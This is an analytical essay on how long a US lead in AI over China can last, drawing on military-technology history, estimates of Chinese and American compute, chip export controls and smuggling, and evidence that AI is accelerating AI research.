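*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) compares the Dreadnought with the F-22. The Dreadnought was faster than earlier battleships and had two to three times the firepower, making every existing fleet obsolete. Germany had been building modern warships for little more than a decade, and its navy at first ignored intelligence about the new design. Germany still caught up within five years because its ordinary industries could do most of the work. Krupp supplied excellent armour, for example, and chemical companies helped develop better propellants for the guns. By Gilli and Gilli's figures, the two navies had similar hit rates at the Battle of Jutland in 1916, with 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German ones hitting their targets.

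China had far more help with stealth aircraft. A Soviet physicist published the theory of reducing radar reflections in 1962, according to The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). China examined an American F-117 that came down in Serbia in 1999, and its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs for stealth fighters. Yet its J-20 took about 20 years to develop, as long as the F-22, and Gilli and Gilli judged the J-20 inferior when it entered service.

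Engines were the worst problem. China spent about $22 billion developing its own between 2010 and 2015, but one exploded during a ground test and the engineers reportedly couldn't work out why. An earlier Chinese engine, for a fighter based on a Russian design, reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours of flight, compared with 400 hours for the original.

Gilli and Gilli argue that imitation is quick only under two conditions. One is that the follower has the laboratories, machines and trained people to use what it learns, which they call absorptive capacity. German steelmakers could switch to building warships, but today's weapons need equipment that civilian companies don't have. During the Cold War, a spy ring told the Soviet Union how to make quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to produce them. The Soviet Union later bought suitable machines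 from a Japanese company, in breach of export controls.

The second condition is that the leader's know-how can be transferred. Much of it is tacit, so people learn it through experience and can't fully write it down. It is also divided among thousands of specialists, so no single recruit or spy can take all of it. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar, and a blueprint won't contain every such lesson. The leader can lose this knowledge too. When the United States tried to remake Fogbank, a material for its nuclear warheads, most of the experts had left and few records remained. Remaking it took ten years and more than $90 million.

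Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses very short-wavelength light to print the smallest features on chips, is another example of a long lead. Chipmakers began mass production with it in 2019, and for years afterwards the Dutch company ASML was the only one selling the machines. Its Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, had long experience with older lithography machines but never brought an EUV machine to market. ASML relies on German mirrors and American light-source technology, so a group of allied countries holds this lead rather than one country.

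Gilli and Gilli's judgment on China is now more than seven years old. ITIF's *China Is Rapidly Becoming a Leading Innovator in Advanced Industries* (2024) found that China was already ahead in some areas and would probably match or overtake Western companies in many others within about a decade. The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities* claims that China has caught up in technology and may be ahead. If China has caught up in stealth aircraft, Gilli and Gilli's theory still explains why it took so long, but it would be a mistake to treat such leads as permanent.

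### Money and organisation

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in his 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it, according to a review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*.

Nuclear weapons are very expensive but require relatively little reorganisation, so a rich and determined state can get them. Even a crude bomb gives it great power. Aircraft carriers are also expensive, and they require a navy to learn a new way of fighting. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. Suicide bombing is cheap, but long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt it. Horowitz attributes this to the organisational change it required.

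On this theory, a leader can lose its advantage even if nobody copies its technology. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its navy was devoted to battleships and saw carriers mainly as bases for spotter planes. The American and Japanese navies turned them into mobile airfields. The Dreadnought also hurt Britain in one respect, because it made Britain's large older fleet obsolete and let Germany compete on more equal terms. Reasoning models may have had a similar effect in AI, because DeepSeek switched to them faster than many American companies that had invested more in older methods.

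Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applied the theory to AI. He expected trained algorithms to spread easily because they are software, and commercial demand to speed this up, as it had with railways. But he warned that leaders would keep more of their advantage if training required more computing power than most countries could afford.

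Both predictions have partly come true. Trained models spread quickly, but the cost of making new ones has kept the number of developers small. At the end of 2026, China is the only close follower, though Horowitz thought companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore might become leaders or fast followers.

### Which parts of AI are hard to copy

A finished model is much easier to copy than any weapon in these cases. China could study the wreck of an F-117 but couldn't make another from it. A copy of a model's weights works as well as the original. The barriers Gilli and Gilli describe therefore do little to protect a model whose weights have leaked.

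They protect the ability to train the next model somewhat better, because that depends on tacit know-how. But AI developers can rebuild such know-how faster than engine makers can, so in this respect AI is closer to the Dreadnought than to the F-22. They can often test an idea in days or weeks with a small experiment, and a computer measures the result. They also use much the same chips and programming tools as their competitors, so a company with good engineers can move into the field quickly, as German steelmakers moved into warships. DeepSeek, for example, quickly released a model to compete with o1.

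The supply chain for advanced chips is closer to the F-22, because it depends on extreme precision, specialised suppliers and years of experience that a stolen design doesn't provide. If the ratio of compute between two countries stays constant, so does the lag between their models. A lead of a few months in models could therefore last for years if it comes from a years-long lead in chipmaking.

### Where the comparison fails

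A country either has an atomic bomb or does not, so one Soviet test ended the American monopoly even though the United States had many more bombs. AI has no comparable test, because the leader keeps moving on to new capabilities. This also makes AI forecasts harder to check. Gordin points out that even "having the bomb" could mean a first test, a large stockpile or a way to deliver it, and predictions about matching the frontier are vaguer still.

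Developers also sell AI to the public, whereas no government could buy an atomic bomb to study. Customers can use a model's answers to train a competing model. A jet engine produces nothing that helps a buyer build another, and China struggled to build its own even after buying Russian ones for years.

AI may also help the follower imitate the leader. A model can write training code, search the literature and suggest how a competitor achieved a result. Gilli and Gilli thought in 2019 that AI could only complement human creativity and intuition. If AI systems can increasingly do this work themselves, a follower will need fewer experienced people to replace the leader's tacit knowledge. But the leader can use the same help, so the lag may not shrink.

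### What the United States did with its monopoly

The United States tried to negotiate international control of the atomic bomb while it was the only country that had one. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes seven proposals for such control made between July 1944 and June 1946. The last two were the American Baruch Plan and the Soviet Gromyko Plan. The Americans wanted international controls in place before they gave up their weapons, the Soviet Union wanted a ban first, and neither plan succeeded.

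The US nuclear monopoly also did not stop Communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, or the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin that June. One reason is that the United States had few bombs at first. By the end of August 1945, it had used both of its finished bombs on Japan, though material for a third was ready, according to Sandboxx's *Could America Have Taken Over the World After WWII?*. American leaders were also unwilling to start a preventive war. To gain more from its lead, the United States would have needed a larger stockpile and a government willing to make threats it might have to carry out.

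The American nuclear monopoly may still have had some value, perhaps by making Washington more willing to promise to defend Western Europe, as it did when it joined NATO in April 1949. But *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) warns that the effects of nuclear weapons on statecraft are very hard to establish. Nobody knows what the Soviet Union would have done if the United States had not had the bomb.

When the monopoly ended, the United States sought a new lead with the hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered work on the bomb to continue in January 1950, five months after the Soviet test, and the resulting lead lasted three years.

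Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites the four-year US monopoly on the atomic bomb as a reason to doubt that the first country to build human-level AI would gain a lasting advantage. The example shows that a government can hold an extraordinary lead for years without gaining control over its main rival. It is weaker evidence about AI that speeds up AI research, because an atomic bomb could not help its owner design a better one.

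The United States had more lasting success in limiting how many other countries got nuclear weapons. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* treats this as a counterexample to the belief that powerful technologies inevitably spread widely. Horowitz notes that many states able to build nuclear weapons chose to rely on an alliance with the United States instead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, nineteen years after the American monopoly ended.

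## Counting compute and judging whether that advantage lasts

At the end of 2025, the United States had roughly five times as much AI compute as Chinese developers could use, though estimates range from three to eight times. The advantage probably did not shrink during 2026. Advanced chips are harder to copy than anything else a follower needs, so they are the most likely source of a lasting lead. But Chinese companies have also bought American chips legally, smuggled them and rented them abroad, and an accurate count of their compute has to include all of these.

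### Converting chips into compute

Counting chips alone is misleading because some are many times faster than others. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), which summarizes data from Epoch AI, reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power. Analysts therefore convert every chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its calculations per second by those of an Nvidia H100. Nvidia's B200 counts as about 2.5, Huawei's Ascend 910C as 0.76, and the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, as 0.15.

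This unit measures a chip's theoretical arithmetic speed. When a chip runs a model, it has to read the weights from memory repeatedly, so memory speed can matter more than arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running models, despite its score of 0.15. Immature software can have the opposite effect, making a chip perform worse than its score suggests. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C performed 60% as well as an H100.

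Chips also wear out, and ChinaTalk doesn't account for those that have failed. The error is small as long as supply grows quickly. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, chips more than five years old make up about 1% of all the compute ever sold (2.5^−5 = 0.01), and those more than three years old make up 6%. Smuggled chips may fail sooner, because Nvidia would not repair them.

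### Estimating the two stocks

In the spring of 2026 ChinaTalk added up the chips that Chinese developers had obtained by every route.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
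| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The first and third rows are based largely on company filings and sales data. The other two come from simulations that draw thousands of random values for each unknown quantity. A colleague separately estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models and reached almost the same total. That agreement is reassuring, although ChinaTalk considers the figure accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

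Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch started with indictments and press investigations, which together alleged that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents had gone missing or been diverted. It then assumed that perhaps a quarter of all diversion comes to light, and discounted allegations that might be false. As a check, it estimated the size of China's black market from the number of dealers and how much each sold. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000.

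Epoch AI estimates the American stock by tracking chips through customs records, which works because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. With a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, that is about 14 million for the United States and 2 million for China. The Chinese figure is close to the 1.8 million total from the first three rows of ChinaTalk's table. Including rented chips lowers the American advantage from about sevenfold to fivefold, and ChinaTalk's full range gives the three to eight times mentioned above.

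Satellite pictures offer an independent check on individual sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the computing power of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on the roofs, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and inferred that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers. They used sales records to work out which chips Huawei probably had available when each building opened. They concluded that the campus was running the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The campus is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, has about 14 times as much compute.

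### Why chips spread more slowly than ideas

Economists call a chip a rival good because only one company can use it at a time. If a Chinese researcher learns an American training method, both countries have it, but a smuggler who takes a thousand chips to Shenzhen gives China only those thousand and must repeat the trip to bring more. RAND compares AI systems to virtual employees, so even if both countries' models were equally good, a country with ten times the compute could run about ten times as many of these employees.

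China can't easily make up the difference at home, because its factories struggle with two steps in particular. The first is lithography, which prints the circuits. China cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so SMIC, its leading chipmaker, uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times, which is slow and raises costs. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best mass-produced chips have 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the chips TSMC makes in Taiwan for Nvidia. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced machines before 2030.

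The second difficulty is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. HBM made up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before Washington restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips that year. It estimates that half will use slower memory, only about 240,000 will contain Chinese HBM, and the rest will depend on smuggled or stockpiled foreign stacks.

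Those 1.5 million chips provide as much compute as 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's output for the year equals 23 million. Huawei therefore makes slightly less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia. On Chinese HBM alone, its share would stay around 1% through 2028. Memory explains most of that gap today, since Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory supply to fall to 11-fold by 2028, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte to rise to 9-fold. Huawei's total deficit would then shrink only from about 200-fold to 100-fold, despite having much more memory.

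Anthropic cited similar figures in May 2026, writing that Huawei would produce 4% of Nvidia's compute in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These match McGuire's high case, which assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. McGuire considered this very generous and gave a central estimate of under 3%, falling to 1%. But Epoch AI has since estimated Huawei's actual production in 2025 at 800,000, so the high case was about right for that year. Both calculations also use the performance Huawei has announced for its future chips, so they are unlikely to underrate the company badly.

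### How long an advantage in supply can last

Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, about 70% of all AI compute is less than a year old (1 − 1/3.3). A country that stopped getting new chips would fall behind by another factor of about three every year, even though it kept its old ones. A compute advantage therefore depends much more on how fast a country gets new chips than on how many it already has.

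Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower. The leader's stock grows by a factor of gl each year, and the follower's by a factor of gf. The follower catches up after t years, when

t = ln R / ln(gf/gl).

If a country has ten times as much compute as a follower, and its compute grows 2.5-fold a year while the follower's grows 3.5-fold, the follower catches up in ln 10 / ln (3.5 / 2.5) = 6.8 years.

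| Yearly growth, follower and leader | Years to catch up from a fivefold lead | From tenfold | From twentyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold and 2.5-fold | 8.8 | 12.6 | 16.4 |
| 3.5-fold and 2.5-fold | 4.8 | 6.8 | 8.9 |
| 5-fold and 2.5-fold | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 3.5-fold and 1.5-fold | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |

How long the lead lasts depends far more on the difference in growth rates than on the size of the lead. In the second row, doubling the lead from tenfold to twentyfold makes it last about two years longer, whereas slowing the leader's growth from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold makes it end about four years sooner.

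A country that is behind in compute can't catch up unless its stock grows faster than the leader's, and there is little sign that China's is growing faster than America's. 何 reports that the United States acquired 78% of the world's new AI compute in the first half of 2026, more than its 72% share since 2022.

Huawei's output could grow quickly after 2028. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, up from about one million in 2028, which is growth of 3.5- to 4.2-fold a year. But Huawei would start with a hundredth of Nvidia's yearly output. If its output kept growing 3.5-fold a year while Nvidia's grew 2.5-fold, it would need almost 14 years to catch up. This is a reason to expect a wide gap into the early 2030s, but not a forecast of when the gap will close, because neither company can keep up such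 growth for that long.

### The controls since October 2022

Washington adopted export controls on AI chips more to limit what China could do with AI than to protect American chipmakers. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* notes that GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips to train and that experts think a training run could need millions by 2030. Each time Washington tightened the rules, Chinese buyers and their suppliers looked for whatever was still allowed.

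| Date | What Washington did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Banned sales of Nvidia's A100 and anything better | Nvidia designed the A800 and H800, with slower connections between chips, and China bought about 240,000 |
| October 2023 | Banned those too | Nvidia designed the H20, and China bought about 1.5 million |
| December 2024 | Restricted HBM | Chinese firms used their stockpile and smuggled more |
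| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | Smugglers moved over $1 billion of chips in about three months |
| December 2025 | Agreed to sales of the H200, a much stronger chip | Licences reportedly limited each customer to 75,000 |
| November 2026 | Restricted the renting of chips abroad | Too early to tell |

Chip smuggling became a large business. In the biggest case, American prosecutors accused several people at the server maker Supermicro, including an executive, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company. Epoch AI estimates that this was about 80,000 chips. Reporters also found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could account for about 86,000 of them through inspections, and nobody has proved where the other roughly 50,000 went.

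Trade statistics suggest further leaks. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that traces illicit trade, could document only 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million. Smuggling estimates therefore depend heavily on inference.

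In December 2026, the chip analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimated in *No Red Flags* that the restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China needed more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts could run about a million of them. Their estimate is above Epoch AI's central estimate but well within Epoch's range, and it may include chips smuggled in 2026.

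Licensed sales could bring chips into China faster than smuggling could. McGuire calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute in one year than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* cites a reported limit on how many chips each customer can buy. Under that limit, ten customers buying the maximum would get 750,000 chips, so sales of three million are unlikely. Even 750,000 would add about a quarter to ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total.

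Until November 2026, a Chinese company could avoid all these rules by renting chips over the internet, because export law covered the sale of a chip but not its remote use. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese developers could train large models this way, because of the delay in sending data abroad. This seems wrong, since Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in South-East Asian data centres. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January to close the loophole, but the Senate had not acted by May.

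The Commerce Department then closed this loophole with a rule issued in November. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, calls it the biggest technology control of Trump's second term. The rule restricts renting American compute in overseas data centres, requires licences for five countries where diversion is common, and makes it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign chip factories. The department also put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists several bills before Congress that would go further.

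Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more without overseas compute, which gives some idea of how much rented chips help. A company's best model is three months old on average if the company replaces it every six months, and six months old if it does so every year. The longer wait would therefore add about three months to Moonshot's average lag by itself, and more if the new models were also weaker. For China as a whole, losing every rented chip would cut ChinaTalk's total from 2.8 million to 1.8 million. That would add two months to the lag, according to the formula, if the frontier's effective compute grows 15-fold a year (g = 15), and about one month if it grows 100-fold.

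### What the controls have achieved

Nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without the controls. McGuire reports that Nvidia used to earn 20 to 25% of its revenue there. If China had kept taking that share of the world's AI compute and the United States had taken 60%, the American advantage in chips on home soil would be about 2.5 to 3 times instead of seven times. In that case, the controls would have lengthened the American lead by four or five months at g = 15, or two to three months at g = 100.

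That is probably the most the controls have achieved, because Chinese companies also have less money. American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones do. McGuire attributes this gap mainly to the controls, reasonably arguing that there is no point in building data centres without chips to put in them. Chan names limited capital as a separate constraint, especially for start-ups. If Chan is right, China's share of purchases would have fallen even without the controls, so the controls have had less effect.

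Still, the people who train Chinese models say the shortage is real. DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint, and Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that access to the restricted chips would make a "huge, really huge" difference. Smuggling eased the shortage but did not end it. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of the compute in China at the end of 2025.

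### Testing the claim of a 12 to 24 month lead

Anthropic argues in *2028* that more chips let a developer run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, which in turn make every chip more productive. It concludes that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", and this is part of its case for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

The first step of the argument is sound, because testing ideas takes compute. But the advantage compounds only if the resulting insights stay in the leading country. If they leak, the follower's lag in algorithms stops growing once it learns from the leader as fast as it would otherwise fall behind.

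Anthropic cites an elevenfold advantage in compute under tighter controls, which it attributes only to "one study". With that advantage, if algorithms improve threefold a year and training compute grows fivefold, the lag formula implies that a 12-month lead requires insights to reach China about three months late. A 24-month lead requires a delay of 33 months. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead, the delays are 8 months and 28 months.

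A delay of three to eight months is believable, given that DeepSeek needed about four to produce its first answer to o1. A delay of 28 months or more is implausible, at least by 2028. If insights reached China six months late in 2026, Chinese research then moved at half the American pace, and nothing leaked for two years, the delay and the lead would both grow to 18 months. For the lead to reach 24 months, Chinese research would have to nearly stop.

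Starting from the measured gap gives a similar answer. CAISI found lags of six to eight months. Raising the American compute advantage from sevenfold to elevenfold adds one to two months, and ending distillation might add another two to four. The total is roughly 9 to 14 months, so the bottom of Anthropic's range is possible if both policies work very well. Reaching the top would require another change, such as AI systems doing much of the research on the leader's larger stock of chips.

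The elevenfold advantage is uncertain. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China if nobody exported or smuggled chips there. The range is wide because Nvidia's newest chips perform about twice as well when measured on less precise arithmetic. Rhodium Group instead compares the whole American stock of compute, not just one year's production, with everything available to Chinese firms. It expects strict enforcement to raise the advantage in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold, close to Anthropic's number.

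Rhodium Group's estimates for 2030 depend as much on Chinese factories as on American policy. In its looser scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent compute through American cloud providers, while in its stricter one, it enforces the rules on smuggling and renting and withdraws the H200 licences. The lags below use the formula with g = 15.

| Scenario for 2030 | Chinese chipmaking expands slowly | Chinese chipmaking expands quickly |
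|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5-fold advantage, 7-month lag | 3-fold advantage, 5-month lag |
| Stricter controls | 17-fold advantage, 13-month lag | 5-fold advantage, 7-month lag |

Compute gives a one-year lead in only one of the four cases, and in none of them at g = 100. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy somewhere between the two, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers disagree.

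### Whether the controls help Chinese chipmakers

The most common argument against the controls is that they push China to build its own chip industry. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that tighter controls speed up this effort and that America should keep China dependent on American chips. If strict controls moved China from the table's slow column to its quick one, the American advantage in 2030 would be fivefold, no better than under loose controls with slow Chinese progress.

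Some evidence supports Huang's view. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI compute in China, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Nvidia's software is good partly because the leading AI companies have spent years finding its faults, and Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's chips could now do the same for Huawei's. Progress has been slow so far. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, failed even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. More recently, Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reported that Chinese chips were beginning to power training runs.

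But China wanted its own chip industry anyway. Anthropic points out that Beijing began its main subsidy programmes years before the controls, and IFP expects the government to reserve part of the market for Chinese chips whatever Washington sells. In that case, American chips would add to Chinese production instead of replacing it. Huawei is also short of memory and lithography machines, and even strong demand for its chips could not fix that quickly. For a long lead, the controls on chipmaking equipment and HBM probably matter more than those on finished chips, because selling the machines would remove Huawei's main obstacle, while selling chips only slightly weakens its incentive to make its own.

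Renting chips to Chinese customers is a possible compromise. If the chips stay in an American company's data centre, the US government could monitor how those customers use them and cut off access later, whereas it could not take back chips that Nvidia had sold.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia loses sales with every new restriction, and Rhodium Group recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer got in touch. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and needs enormous numbers of chips, so it gains if they can't buy any. It has also argued that America can safely slow down only if China does too. All this is a good reason to rely on production figures and customs data over either company's forecasts, though it doesn't show that either company is wrong.

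Scarcity has also made Chinese developers more efficient, but they publish most of their methods, so American companies can use them too. Epoch AI notes, for example, that a way of running models that needed less HBM would relieve both Huawei's shortage and Nvidia's.

### Electricity, Taiwan and rare earths

Anthropic and McGuire both accept that China is well supplied with electricity. Plentiful power lets China run inefficient chips cheaply, but it can't make up for chips the country doesn't have. Chinese electricity would matter more if a shortage of power, or the growing public opposition that Rhodium Group describes, slowed data centre construction in the United States. If the growth of the American stock of compute fell to 1.5-fold a year while China's rose to 3.5-fold, as in the bottom row of the growth table, a tenfold lead would last less than three years.

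Taiwan is a greater danger to the lead, because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips there. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as America's, but this covers every product that contains chips, and the balance in AI could be quite different. Huawei increasingly relies on factories in mainland China, while Nvidia has no comparable substitute for TSMC. If a blockade stopped the growth of America's stock of AI compute and China's merely doubled every year, a tenfold lead would be gone in a little over three years.

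China can also put direct pressure on the chip supply chain. It has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors and supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers use, according to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that China has already cut off rare earths and magnets in response to American restrictions, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Washington had to let Nvidia resume sales to restart the shipments.

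## Weighing the other assets that might last

An asset is more likely to preserve a lead if followers cannot copy, buy or steal it, and if it grows with use, so that whoever has the most of it finds it easier to get more.

| Asset | How a follower could get it | Does it grow with use? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Build or steal a model good enough to do it | Yes, if each model speeds up work on the next |
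| Models kept internal | Steal the weights | Only through the research they do |
| Revenue and capital | Win customers, investors or state funding | Yes, if revenue buys more compute |
| Data from users | Attract its own users | Yes, though each extra conversation probably adds less |
| Electricity | Build power stations and grids | No |
| Adoption across the economy | Train workers and reorganise businesses | Yes |

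### Automated AI research

Automated AI research means using AI models to build better ones. A developer has its best model write training code, run experiments and work out why they failed. The developer then finds improvements sooner, and its next model can do more of this work. Qi argues that this loop could turn China's fairly steady time lag into a lasting difference in research speed, especially while American companies are also blocking distillation. Qi accepts that there is not yet enough evidence of such a difference.

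If a follower later speeds up just as much as the leader did, the loop by itself leaves the follower the same number of months behind, but the leader makes more progress in each of those months.

Suppose a leader made one unit of progress last year and a follower is eight months behind, so the follower starts two-thirds of a unit behind. The leader needs 12 months for the next unit, 6 for the one after and 3 for the third, so it completes all three by month 21.

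| Follower's research speed at each level of capability, compared with the leader's | Distance behind at month 21 | Lag in reaching the leader's month-21 level |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.8 units | 8 months |
| 80% | 2.3 units | 15 months |
| 50% | 2.8 units | 37 months |

Even a follower that speeds up exactly as the leader did ends up almost three times as far behind in capability. Its lag in time grows only if it progresses more slowly than the leader did at the same capability level, which a chip shortage could cause.

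*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and compute for experiments are equally important, and research speed is proportional to the square root of their product. A follower with equally productive researchers but a fifth of the leader's compute would work at 45% of the leader's speed (1/√5). If AI did all the research, having less compute would also limit the follower to a fifth as many AI researchers, and its speed would fall to 20%. But the leading American company may have only about twice as much compute as a Chinese national project would, which would raise the two speeds to 71% and 50%.

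These figures leave out borrowing, which has helped keep the Chinese lag short so far. Chinese developers also have their own capable models to use for research. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind on the Progress Index, and every Chinese company can download it. Chinese developers may also be using American models, since the US security agencies allege that MiniMax used Claude Code to write its internal software. So if AI greatly speeds up research in America, it will probably start to do so in China within months.

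The leader would keep more of its advantage if its internal models were much better at research than anything the follower could use. Secrets might also last longer if AI systems did the research, because they don't change employers or discuss their work at conferences.

### Signs that the loop has begun

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the previous pace. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. It found no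 obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

If overall progress doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why:

1. Effective compute depends on training compute as well as algorithms. If only algorithmic progress speeds up, it has to go perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
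2. Better algorithms require experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments is unchanged, labour has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic gain. Cotra allows for a gain of 2 to 3 times, so labour has to speed up 4 to 9 times.
3. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more work. Cotra's guess for today is a tenfold speed-up.

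Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold increase. Kwa (2026), also at METR, starts instead from the amount of code Anthropic merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive.

In Cotra's model, the loop could also stall, because without more compute for experiments, each further doubling of algorithmic progress takes at least four times as much labour.

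METR's main estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other labs are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump when Mythos arrived, and that only the internal models make a sustained acceleration clear. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. The redactions make METR's conclusions hard to check, but they suggest that Anthropic thinks competitors could copy part of what makes its research fast.

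The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation for Anthropic's acceleration in a LessWrong thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same about a year later. Anthropic's speedup may therefore be a delayed benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning, with AI researchers contributing little. If so, Chinese developers could benefit too, because the technique spreads between companies. METR's evidence about the cause is redacted, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

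OpenAI's pretraining figures show a similar acceleration. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the log-perplexity of the company's base models, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability a model gave to the text fragment that came next. A lower number means better prediction. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that the decline sped up sevenfold starting in February 2026, from 0.022 to 0.156 a year. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that competitors can see from the figures where OpenAI stands, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

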